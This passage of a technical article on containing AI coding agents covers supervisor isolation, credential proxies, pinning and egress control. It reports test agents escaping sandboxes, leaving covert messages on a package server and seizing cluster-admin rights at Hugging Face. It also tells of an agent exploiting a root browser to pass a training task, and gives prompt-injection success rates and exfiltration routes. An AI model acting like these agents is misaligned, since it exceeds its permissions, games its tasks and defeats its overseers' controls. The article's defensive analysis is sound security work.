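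The supervisor can treat requests to the same service differently, for example by allowing reads but refusing writes. NVIDIA has also added a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within limits set by the operator. If the permissions are too broad, the prover gives a specific action that would exceed the limits. This could catch a rule that is broader than its author intended, but not a flaw in the program that enforces the rule.

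If the supervisor and the agent run in separate containers on one machine, they still share a kernel. Code that takes control of that kernel can read the supervisor's memory, including the real credentials.

### Airlock's two virtual machines

Airlock, from November 2026, divides OpenShell between two virtual machines. It also addresses the weakness that an ordinary virtual machine's memory can be read by the host's kernel. Because of this weakness, a second ordinary virtual machine no longer protects the supervisor if escaped code takes over the host.

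Abdollahi and colleagues therefore use confidential virtual machines. The processor and a small layer of firmware keep each machine's memory private, even from the host that started it. Airlock uses Arm's version of this technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

In Airlock's unusually pessimistic threat model, the attacker may control the agent's kernel as well as the host's operating system and virtual machine monitor, and these host components may cooperate with the agent. Airlock still has to trust the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's virtual machine, including its kernel. It also relies on the user to choose sensible policies.

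The researchers divided the components as follows:

| Component | Virtual machine | Task | If the agent's kernel is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Supervisor's | Receives the user's tasks, policies and credentials | Keeps working |
| Compute driver | Supervisor's | Tells the launcher to create a sandbox | Keeps working |
| Supervisor | Supervisor's | Checks network requests and adds credentials | Keeps working |
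| File monitor | Supervisor's | Checks every file request | Keeps working, but can't verify which account made a request |
| Launcher | Agent's | Creates the agent's container | The attacker controls it |
| Broker | Agent's | Starts the agent and intercepts its connections | The attacker controls it |

The agent's virtual machine has no network or disk of its own. Even its root file system is a folder that the supervisor's virtual machine provides. The host would normally carry network and file requests between the two machines, but Airlock gives them shared memory that the host can't read. The firmware notifies each machine when new data arrives.

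When Airlock starts a sandbox, the compute driver contacts the launcher, which creates a container with an unprivileged account and no capabilities. The supervisor then connects to the broker, which starts the agent. The supervisor's virtual machine opens all these connections and accepts none from the agent's side. A hostile broker can send false requests over the existing connection, but the supervisor checks each one against the network policy before connecting to any destination.

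An agent can still steal credentials if a remote service sends them back. A badly designed service might, for example, repeat a request's headers in its reply, including the access token that the supervisor just added. The researchers suggest using credentials that work only with a key the agent never receives.

File rules are harder to preserve after a kernel compromise because they can differ between accounts. The file monitor applies the rules for the user ID in each request, but the agent's kernel supplies that ID. A compromised kernel could put root's ID on a request, and the monitor would then apply root's rules, which may be looser than the ones the user wrote for the agent. The monitor would still reject requests from accounts for which it has no rules and requests for paths outside the folder it provides. A cautious user would therefore keep secrets out of that folder rather than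 rely on the agent's rules to protect them.

A developer could use two ordinary virtual machines to separate the supervisor from the agent in the same way. The developer would have to trust the host's kernel and virtual machine monitor, but a compromise of the agent's guest kernel would no longer expose the supervisor's credentials.

### Airlock's prototypes and costs

No commercial processor with CCA was available when the researchers built Airlock, so they made two prototypes. One ran in QEMU, which simulates CCA, and showed that the parts worked together. The other ran on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small computer whose chip lacks CCA, and used software in place of the missing hardware. The researchers could therefore estimate Airlock's speed but couldn't test how well real CCA hardware separates the two machines.

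For the speed test, the researchers ran the OpenClaw assistant with the model GPT-6.1 Sol on 12 tasks, six times in each setup. The baseline was unmodified OpenShell in one confidential virtual machine. Both setups had the same total memory and number of processor cores. The table gives mean seconds per task, where local time leaves out waiting for the model and for remote tools:

| Main demand of the task | Total, OpenShell | Total, Airlock | Local, OpenShell | Local, Airlock |
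|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 66.7 | 64.3 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| Memory | 86.0 | 95.8 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Network | 104.3 | 114.1 | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| All tasks | 85.7 | 91.4 | 15.5 | 20.7 |

Local time rose by a third, but total time rose by only 7% because more than 70% of the total was spent waiting for the model. The totals are also noisy. Disk tasks finished slightly faster with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Local time per step rose by 28% overall. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

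Keeping the outside audit log adds more delay. Before Airlock opens a new encrypted web connection, it waits for the log to store a record of the connection. Each wait lasted about a quarter of a second, and an average task opened almost 15 connections. With the log on, tasks took 95.0 seconds on average, about 11% longer than with plain OpenShell.

Some workloads would slow down more. Large transfers between the agent and the supervisor ran at less than half the baseline speed. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but small writes that had to go straight to disk took about 2.5 times as long. Databases often write this way, so a test suite that uses a local database might slow down noticeably. The researchers expect real CCA hardware to reduce the overhead. However, the baseline already ran in a confidential virtual machine, so these figures don't include the overhead of moving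 an agent from an ordinary laptop to such a machine.

### What Airlock excludes

Airlock's guarantees don't cover physical attacks, flaws in the processor or its firmware, or misuse of remote services that the policy allows. The host controls when the two virtual machines run, so it can still stop or slow either one. A hostile agent and a hostile host could also exchange small amounts of information through timing or the few device operations that the host still handles.

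Stored files need separate protection, because a hostile host could read the disk or replace it with an older copy. The researchers tried adding ShieldFS, an encrypted file system that detects such replacements. On their board, it slowed large reads in the baseline from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, mainly because the chip has no hardware for encryption. Intel and AMD have their own confidential virtual machines, but Airlock doesn't support them yet.

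## Credentials, local services and files that other programs trust

Suppose a developer runs an agent under its own account in a virtual machine, then makes three changes for convenience. The developer gives the agent a GitHub token to upload its work and a connection to the laptop's Docker engine to build containers, and opens the shared project folder in an editor on the host. The agent's account has the same limited privileges as before, but escaped code can now change the developer's projects on GitHub, use the Docker engine to act as root, or write a file that the editor runs as the developer.

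### Hardy's compiler

The engine and the editor can both become confused deputies. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains the term with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there could write debugging information to any file the user named. It also kept statistics in its own folder, so the operators let it write to everything in that folder, including the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging information. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write to the file, not the user's, and the compiler overwrote the records.

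Hardy found no sensible check to add to the compiler. Users had good reasons to name files in other folders, some might have legitimate access to the compiler's own folder, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one there. The code that wrote the debugging information was correct until the operators gave the compiler another permission.

Tymshare then let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two choices, and other kinds of authority didn't involve files at all. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

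Hardy's solution was to pass open handles instead of names. The operators would give the compiler a handle to the statistics file, and the user would give it a handle to the output file. A user who can't open the billing file has no handle to pass. UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture slides attribute the original problem to too much ambient authority and suggest the same remedy.

Most developer tools still work like Tymshare's compiler. They accept a file name or a request from the agent and act on it with their own permissions. Many also run commands from files, so the damage can go well beyond one overwritten file. A stolen token is a slightly different problem, because the remote service is working as designed when it accepts the token as proof of permission from whoever sends it.

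### Pillar's tests of four coding agents

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe several months of research at the company Pillar Security on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, without breaking the sandbox. They conclude that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host later trusts.

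The series lists fixes for five of its seven findings. Google lowered the severity of the other two, both in Antigravity, because it considered them difficult to exploit. Pillar sells software that monitors how files pass from agents to other programs, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem. But the vendors fixed most of what it reported, and the Claude Code incidents described earlier followed a similar pattern.

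### Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment

The first step is to remove secrets from everything the agent can read. Besides the project files mentioned earlier, Anthropic lists Git passwords stored as plain text, login files for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, container registry tokens, Kubernetes settings and private keys. It suggests giving the agent copies of only the source files it needs. A project's Git history may also contain passwords deleted from the current files.

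Environment variables also need to be restricted. A harness started from a terminal inherits every variable set there. A launcher can instead start the harness with an empty environment and add back the few variables it needs.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that even if a developer keeps credentials in a secrets manager, a service that stores them centrally, code written by the agent can still read any secret the developer copies into the agent's environment.

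The agent's environment may still have to hold some credential. In OpenAI's setup, the program that carries out the agent's commands needs a key to connect to OpenAI, and hostile code in the same environment can read it. OpenAI limits this key to connecting environments. The more powerful application key, which can manage sessions and run the model, stays outside the environment.

### Letting a supervisor add the credentials

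A supervisor can let the agent use a service without seeing the password, in four steps:

1. The agent's program sends a request with no credential, or with a fake one, as in Airlock.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the requested action.
3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor adds the real credential and sends it on.
4. The supervisor logs the request and returns the reply.

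Encryption complicates step 3. Most programs encrypt their web traffic all the way to the destination, so an ordinary proxy can't read the request or add anything to it. Anthropic describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which works with any web service but requires the agent's programs to trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, the developer can give the agent a special tool, which avoids managing certificates and can be limited to the actions the agent needs. For example, the agent asks the tool to upload a branch, and a service outside the sandbox adds the login and contacts the Git server.

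Because programs can bypass proxy settings, Anthropic's hardened container has no network at all, only a local socket that leads to the proxy.

The supervisor can become a confused deputy, because it acts on the agent's request with someone else's credential. If it holds a token that can delete GitHub projects and checks only that a request goes to GitHub, the agent can delete projects without seeing the token. The supervisor should therefore check the action as well as the destination, and the token should have as few permissions as possible. If several agents share a supervisor, it must also identify which agent sent each request. Giving each agent its own account and socket makes this easier, because Linux lets the supervisor check which account is on the other end of a local connection.

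### Narrow and short-lived tokens

A token's scope determines which actions it allows on which resources, and its lifetime determines how long it works. For an agent that fixes bugs in one project, the developer could issue a token that allows uploads to that project and expires after an hour.

A short lifetime helps most when a token leaks and nobody finds it until later, for example in a log or a backup. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, reports that 64% of the valid secrets it first found in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

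Expiry does much less against code that uses a token immediately. A token copied at a random moment has on average half its lifetime left, so hostile code can use an hour-long token for about 30 minutes. In the Hugging Face break-in described below, an agent used one stolen credential to become administrator of two clusters within a second, according to Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test*. Narrowing that credential's scope would have helped, whereas shortening its lifetime would hardly have made a difference.

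Code may also be able to get a new token when the old one expires. Cloud machines often provide temporary credentials to any program that requests them from a certain local address, so the agent's network rules should block that address. Signing keys are even more dangerous. A service uses such a key to mark its tokens as genuine, and anyone who has the key can make unlimited valid tokens. OpenAI notes that the agents in its test run, mentioned earlier, found such a key, so they didn't need to keep hidden code running on the server.

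### Closing local sockets

Some services on a developer's machine have far more authority than the agent and will use it for any program that can contact them:

| Local service | What it may do for hostile code | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Container engine that runs as root | Almost anything on the host | A rootless engine inside the agent's virtual machine |
| SSH key agent | Log in to servers as the developer | A supervisor that handles Git requests for one project |
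| Desktop password store | Provide saved passwords while it is unlocked | No access |
| Login session's service manager | Start programs outside the sandbox's rules | No access |
| Database | Read or change the developer's data | A separate database with test data |
| Credential service on a cloud machine | Issue temporary credentials for the machine's cloud role | No access |

An SSH key agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, keeps the developer's private keys in memory and signs login requests. It never gives out the keys, so hostile code can't copy them from it, but while the code can contact the key agent, it can log in to any server that accepts those keys. OpenSSH can ask the developer to confirm each use of a key, which offers some protection, but people who approve most prompts from a coding agent may approve these too.

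Running the agent under a separate account automatically blocks its access to many of these sockets. Linux lets a process connect to a socket file only if it can write to the file, and the developer's session sockets are normally in a folder that other accounts can't open. An agent that runs under the developer's own account needs extra rules, such as the newer Landlock rules for sockets. Removing the environment variable that contains a socket's address isn't enough, because hostile code can search for the socket without it.

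In a container, the safest option is not to mount the socket. Mounting it read-only protects only the file, so code can still connect to the service behind it and send requests. Services that listen on a network port often accept connections from any account on the machine. A separate network namespace prevents the agent from reaching them.

Cohen and colleagues recommend blocking privileged local services unless the agent explicitly needs them. If the agent needs one, the developer has to consider everything the service can do, because the sandbox no longer limits what the agent can do through it.

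### Files that start programs

Project folders contain many files that make other programs run code. An editor may load a list of tasks, Git may run a hook, and a Python extension may start the interpreter in the project's own folder. Cohen and colleagues advise treating such configuration as sensitive and asking for approval when an agent creates or changes it.

A sandbox can enforce part of this by mounting the configuration read-only on top of the writable project. On Linux, the agent can't rename or delete a mounted folder from inside the sandbox, which solves the renaming problem described earlier. The folder has to exist before it can be mounted, so if the project has no editor settings yet, the launcher should create an empty settings folder and mount it read-only. Otherwise the agent can create its own settings.

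Like any blocklist, a list of protected files may be incomplete. Giving the agent a separate copy of the project is safer here too, if the developer fetches only the agent's commits. Git doesn't transfer hooks or local Git settings with commits. Commits can still include editor tasks and build scripts, which the developer has to review.

Read-only files can't solve the whole problem, because the agent's job is to write code that someone will run. If the developer runs the project's tests on the host, any hostile code in them has the developer's authority. The developer can instead run the tests and the editor's helper programs in the agent's virtual machine. Visual Studio Code, for example, can keep its window on the host and run most extensions inside a container. A hostile script that one of these helpers starts then has no more access than the agent. This reduces P(R) in the reach calculation.

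But someone will eventually merge the code and run it with more authority, perhaps on a company's servers. The permissions on the developer's laptop no longer matter then, so review has to catch anything hostile.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards because it was measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws. The agents were looking for the answers to their test tasks, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

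The agents had no direct internet access. To let them install software, OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package server made by the company JFrog, inside its research network. The agents' authority grew as follows:

| Date | What the agents started with | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| May | A package server credential that many workloads shared | A place to leave messages for one another |
| June 26 | The same credential and a flaw in the server | Administrator rights over the server |
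| July 8–9 | Access to the rebuilt server and another flaw | The internet, through the server's connection |
| July 9 | Code running in a test sandbox | Root in the virtual machine around the sandbox |
| July 10–11 | Hugging Face users' tokens that were already public | Code running on Hugging Face's production servers |
| July 11–12 | Service credentials from those servers | Root on at least one machine and administrator rights in Hugging Face's clusters |
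| July 19 | Access to OpenAI's package server and a flaw in the Linux kernel | Root on the machine underneath and administrator rights in one of OpenAI's own clusters |

The events of July 19 triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face break-in, though they were not part of the break-in itself.

### How the package server became the way out

OpenAI had set up the package server partly to limit the agents' access, by letting them install packages without contacting the public internet themselves. But the shared credential also let them write files to the server, so they could build a message board without exploiting a software flaw. A separate, read-only credential for each workload would probably have prevented that, and would have made it easier to see which workload had made a request.

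The server could also contact the internet, and the agents exploited flaws that made it fetch things for them. This made it a confused deputy, because it used its permission to connect on behalf of agents that had none. Through it, the agents reached a public bug tracker and Hugging Face, so its connection evidently wasn't limited to sites that provide packages. Willison (2026) points to JFrog's release notes, which list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

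Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that this was simply bad design, because OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but let them all reach the same service, which had network access. That seems mostly right. Previously unknown flaws are hard to prevent, but OpenAI could have limited what the server could do if someone exploited one. Any service that holds authority on behalf of agents, including a supervisor, becomes an attractive target and needs tight limits.

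OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, after the server had gone down. But the rebuilt server still gave tokens to clients that hadn't logged in, and by July 8 the agents were on the internet again.

### Broad and narrow permissions at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. The agents uploaded datasets that made these servers disclose credentials and later run commands. Eventually, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers. Hugging Face manages the servers with Kubernetes, software that runs containers across groups of machines called clusters.

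The agents' further access depended heavily on which credential they found. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary credential for the machine it was on. The agent could use it to read information about that machine and its own group of containers, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's stored secrets.

Another agent started from a similar server and got much further. It obtained tokens for a storage driver whose role, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, allowed creating containers anywhere in the cluster. The agent used this permission to become root on the machine. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* credits Hugging Face with openly admitting that the role was too broad and that no policy blocked dangerous containers. A storage driver needs some power over the machines it serves, but probably not permission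 to start arbitrary containers.

The most damaging credential belonged to an internal service that connected users to clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential in several clusters and added it to the administrator group. Delinea quotes the company as saying that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one container to controlling machines and clusters. A separate credential for each cluster, with only the permissions the connection service needed, would have blocked this route or at least slowed the agents down.

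### Where permissions stopped the agents

The refused machine credential is the incident's clearest evidence for least privilege, because the agent had escaped and held a valid credential but still couldn't read the secrets. Hugging Face's controls also refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. But the agents could read one secret object that contained 136 keys. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how well the permissions worked, because one overly broad grant can expose many keys.

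OpenAI's network controls also stopped an agent from connecting directly to the internet after it had become root in the virtual machine around its sandbox. Root access there didn't give it control over the rules outside the machine. The agent then got out through the package server. Some later attempts to gain administrator rights on that server failed on July 9, but four days later the agents succeeded by exploiting another flaw.

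On July 19, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline places this more than an hour before they became root on the machine under the package server. They apparently didn't need the kernel flaw to read the secrets, because the cloud credentials they had already found gave them enough access. Patching the kernel would have been sensible but would not have protected those secrets.

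### A browser that ran as root

OpenAI found a smaller example when it reviewed earlier training runs. An agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a local copy of a social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access, and changed the time.

The browser didn't need root privileges to display a website. If it had run under an ordinary account, the agent would have had to find another flaw or fail the task.

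The training system rewarded the agent for succeeding, which may have taught the model to look for similar shortcuts. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model used in the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody can tell from this one case how much the browser's privileges contributed. Still, unnecessary privileges in a training environment may do harm long after the session ends, because the model can learn from using them.

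### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded with a mixture of narrower permissions, stronger isolation, monitoring and changes to training:

| Change | Is it least privilege? |
|---|---|
| Removing the shared credential and limiting requests to the package server | Yes, although the agents still found another way through |
| Removing the package server from the research environment | Yes, because the agents lost access to a service that could act for them |
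| Limiting outgoing connections, including indirect ones through shared services | Yes, applied to the network |
| Preventing workloads from changing their own network limits | Yes, and it protects the other limits |
| Running risky code in virtual machines | Mainly isolation, although escaped code also shares less with the host |
| Adding sensors and monitoring the models' written reasoning | No, this detects misuse of authority |
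| Training models to stay within bounds | No, this makes misuse less likely |

On July 19, the agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines. These may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The rule against workloads changing their own limits addresses this kind of action, as a workload that runs tests has no reason to open internal machines to internet traffic.

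OpenAI's plan is much more specific about networks than about credentials. It doesn't describe narrower roles for the cloud credentials that could read 956 secrets or the cluster accounts that led to administrator rights. OpenAI may have changed these roles without listing the changes. Narrowing them matters at least as much as the network rules, because an agent that finds an equally powerful credential inside a better sandbox could still do a lot of damage to any service the sandbox lets it contact.

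Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports stricter rules on which containers its clusters accept, which is an application of least privilege. The company also replaced the affected credentials, which locks out anyone who still has the old ones. But a new credential with the same permissions is just as dangerous if stolen.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to stop them. But the system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and an agent that finds an administrator credential may need only a second to use it.

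## Working with injection filtering, egress control and pinning

Injection filtering can stop an attack before the agent runs anything, pinning can keep a malicious package off the machine, and egress control can stop stolen data from leaving it. When one of them fails, the agent's permissions determine how much damage the attack can do.

### How often filters fail

Anthropic trains its models to ignore instructions hidden in content and runs probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Claude Code's auto mode adds a classifier that checks the model's proposed actions.

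In May 2026, Anthropic reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. The benchmark came from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them.

If 100 attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be:

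1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For p = 0.1%, this is 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, which is odd because an attacker who adapts should do better than one who doesn't. Rounding could explain it, since a true rate of 0.055% would appear as 0.1% and give 5.4% after 100 attempts. The weaknesses could also be concentrated in a few scenarios. If one scenario in fifteen had a 1.5% success rate per attempt and the others had 0%, the average would still be 0.1%, but the attacker would succeed in only 5.2% of scenarios within 100 attempts. The published figures fit either explanation.

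Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives newer figures from a different benchmark, which grew out of public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Against the best model from another company, the success rate with fifteen attempts was 9.2%. These figures don't show whether filtering has improved since May, because the earlier benchmark used different attacks. The attacks were also fixed in advance, which the system card warns can give a false sense of security.

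A harder test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through training. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios:

| Attacker | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger version | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

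The successes clearly cluster in some scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 2.05% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the earlier attacker succeeded in only 18. A low average can therefore hide a few tasks in which an attacker succeeds repeatedly.

These rates are probably much higher than most users would experience. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the test scenarios, and a real attacker rarely gets 200 attempts at a known target. But an attacker can put the same text in a popular project and reach thousands of agents. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attack on a thousand agents would succeed once on average.

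In browser tests, auto mode stopped every attack in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 10 of the scenarios. Red teamers had developed the attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how auto mode would do against an attacker who studied it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document.

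Auto mode also tries to catch overeager actions, in which the model goes beyond what the user asked without an attacker's involvement. In May, Anthropic reported that auto mode caught about 83% of these and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. If the classifier misses an agent's attempt to find a password that would help it finish a task, running the agent under an account with no access to the password file still blocks the attempt.

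### Instructions that look legitimate

In Anthropic's February phishing test, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This is a different kind of failure, because the user had pasted the instructions. The company thinks a human contractor would have followed them too.

A better injection filter might not have changed this result much. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on the injection tests, but it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared it with. Resisting a stranger's instructions in a web page and questioning the user's request seem to be partly separate abilities.

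Running Claude under an account that can't read the credentials file works only if the task doesn't need those credentials. If the employee had asked Claude to update a cloud service, Claude would have needed some way to log in, and the damage would have depended on what that login allowed.

After the test, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. The staff added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

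Injected instructions can also outlast a session if they get into the memory or project instruction files that many agents load at startup. NVIDIA recommends blocking all agent writes to instruction and configuration files, even when the user approves them. The operating system can enforce this for project instructions, but an agent must be able to write to its own memory. Giving each project a separate memory at least keeps a bad entry from spreading to other projects. Injections can also reach an agent through another agent's summary of a web page, which it may trust more than the page itself.

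### What a network allowlist permits

NVIDIA considers egress control mandatory because hostile code with free network access can upload files or let an attacker control the machine remotely. The simplest version is to have no network at all. When a task needs some access, an allowlist specifies the permitted destinations. A common arrangement works like this:

1. The sandbox blocks all outgoing connections except those to a local proxy.
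2. A program asks the proxy to connect to a host, such as the npm registry.
3. The proxy refuses if the host isn't on the list.
4. It looks up the host's network address and refuses if the address belongs to the laptop or a private network.
5. It opens the connection and passes the data along.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's rules for network destinations. A rule for `example.com` covers only that host, while `*.example.com` covers its subdomains. If one rule allows a destination and another denies it, Codex denies it. The proxy that enforces these rules is optional and off by default. If a user turns on network access for commands without also turning on the proxy, those commands have unrestricted network access.

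Codex's cloud version also changes the rules between stages. The network is available during setup, when Codex installs the project's dependencies, and by default Codex turns it off before the agent starts. Secrets are available only during setup. This protects them from the agent but not from a hostile package, because an installation script like the jscrambler hook would run while both the secrets and the network are available. A developer can reduce this risk by pinning the packages and using setup credentials that can do little more than download them.

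An allowlist can also fail while enforcing its rules correctly. Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own API, which the allowlist permitted. Anthropic then added a proxy that rejects keys like the attacker's. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, because an approved server might otherwise contact an unapproved one on the agent's behalf.

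Many allowlists contain services that accept uploads from anyone with an account. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for agents that handle unpublished security reports, says its own list includes GitHub and several Google services. Magpie also runs GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox. This prevents sandboxed commands from reading the tool's login token, but it also exempts the tool from the network rules. Magpie relies on a person to confirm each change the tool makes. For stronger protection, it suggests a firewall in the operating system, which also covers commands outside the sandbox.

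In October 2026, researchers at the security startup AIR reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), code inside the sandbox could make an approved server pass data to an attacker's server, even though the sandbox never contacted the attacker directly. AIR said Vercel did not yet know how to fix the flaw. The researchers had found no sign that anyone had exploited it but could not rule that out.

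OpenAI's package server similarly made connections for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review that followed that break-in. The review found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an outside company's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

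When egress control fails, an attacker can steal only what the code can read. The code in Claude Cowork's virtual machine could upload the user's workspace but not the passwords in the host's keychain. This limits the damage, but a workspace full of contracts or customer records may be worth more to an attacker than the passwords.

### Fixing a hostname to one address

Programs use the domain name system (DNS) to look up a hostname's current address, and whoever controls the name can change that address. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a hostname resolves to a harmless public address when the proxy checks it and to a private address when the program connects. Hostile code could then contact a service inside the developer's network.

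The remedy is to look up the address once, check it and connect to that same address. This is a form of egress control because it restricts where traffic goes, though people often call it pinning too. Sandlock does this when it starts a command. Codex checks the address before allowing a hostname, but OpenAI warns that this only reduces the risk, because complete protection would require connecting to the checked address.

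Large services often change their IP addresses, so a long session that relies on fixed addresses may lose access to a permitted site. Many unrelated websites also share addresses, so a rule that checks only the address could allow more than the developer intended. Checking both the domain name and the address is safer.

DNS lookups also need to be restricted, because a request can carry information to whoever runs the domain. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated, trusted DNS servers. If hostile code still sends data this way, a separate account limits the data to files that account can read.

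### Exact versions and hashes

JavaScript projects usually list their dependencies as ranges. The entry `^8.13.0` accepts any later release of version 8, so a new installation could have downloaded the malicious jscrambler 8.14.0. Version pinning replaces the range with one exact version.

Pinning a dependency to a version number or tag protects against changes only if nobody can attach that label to different contents. The npm registry doesn't let publishers reuse a version number, but the publisher of a container image can move a tag such as `node:24` to a new image at any time.

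Hash pinning identifies the contents themselves. A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same string. When someone approves a file F, the installer records H(F). When it later downloads a file F′, it accepts the file only if:

H(F′) = H(F)

What a developer should record depends on what they want to pin:

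| Item | What to record | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages | The lockfile, which contains an exact version and a hash for every package, including indirect dependencies | Anything that a package downloads when it runs |
| Container image | The image's SHA-256 digest instead of its tag | Anything that the container downloads after it starts |
| Local tool | The version and hash of its code | The data that the tool reads |
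| Remote tool's definition | A hash of its name, description and parameters | The code on the server and the results it returns |

An agent that only needs to run an existing project should use `npm ci` rather than `npm install`. `npm ci` installs exactly what the lockfile contains and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's dependency list, whereas `npm install` may update the lockfile.

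A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since its hash was recorded, not that the file is safe. If an agent had added jscrambler to a project for the first time on July 11, npm would have recorded the malicious release's hash in the lockfile, and the same malware would have passed every later check. Waiting before adopting new releases helps because other people may discover the problem first. The package manager pnpm has a setting that blocks releases younger than a chosen age.

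But waiting to update also delays security fixes, and a pinned image keeps its old flaws until someone updates it. Apache Magpie pins the programs that build its Linux sandbox but lets Claude Code, its harness, update itself above a minimum version. Fixes to the harness therefore arrive quickly, but a malicious release would run outside the sandbox with the harness's authority.

Minimal privileges can protect the pins. An agent that can edit the lockfile can replace an approved version, either because of an injection or to fix a failing build. A developer can make the lockfile read-only during ordinary tasks and review dependency changes separately. If a malicious package gets through anyway, it runs under an account that can't read the developer's keys.

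### Tools that change after approval

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a definition of each tool, which includes its name, description and parameters. The description goes into the model's context, so a malicious server could put instructions in it. The harness can hash the definition when the user approves it and ask for approval again if the hash changes.

For a tool on someone else's server, the harness can pin little more than the tool's definition. The provider can change the code without changing the definition, and the harness has no copy of the code to check. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and recommends treating others as untrusted. It also suggests trying a remote tool with fake data first, which can expose a tool that is already malicious but can't rule out harmful changes later.

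The developer's operating system can limit what data the agent sends to a remote tool, but not what the tool does with that data once it reaches the provider's server. A calendar tool may need the user's appointments, for example, but an agent that uses it doesn't need access to the source code of every project.

A pinned tool can still return hostile text. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes malware checks and then loads a project's README, where an attacker has hidden instructions. Pinning the README to an exact revision would preserve those instructions. The harness therefore has to filter the results of trusted tools too, preferably before the model reads them. If a result causes the agent to upload data through an approved service, the log will record only a successful, authorized request.

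### Multiplying the probabilities

A simple model shows how the controls work together. Suppose hostile text causes a loss only if four things happen in one session. The text reaches the agent (H), it steers the model (S), the resulting command runs outside the sandbox (O), and the network rules let the stolen data out (N). If D is the average loss when all four happen, the expected loss per session is:

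E = P(H) · P(S | H) · P(O | H, S) · P(N | H, S, O) · D

The vertical bar means "given that". P(S | H), for instance, is the probability that the text steers the model, given that it has reached the agent. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

| Part of the formula | Control that lowers it | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| P(H) | Pinning, for text in packages and tool definitions | 2% |
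| P(S \| H) | Injection filtering | 5% |
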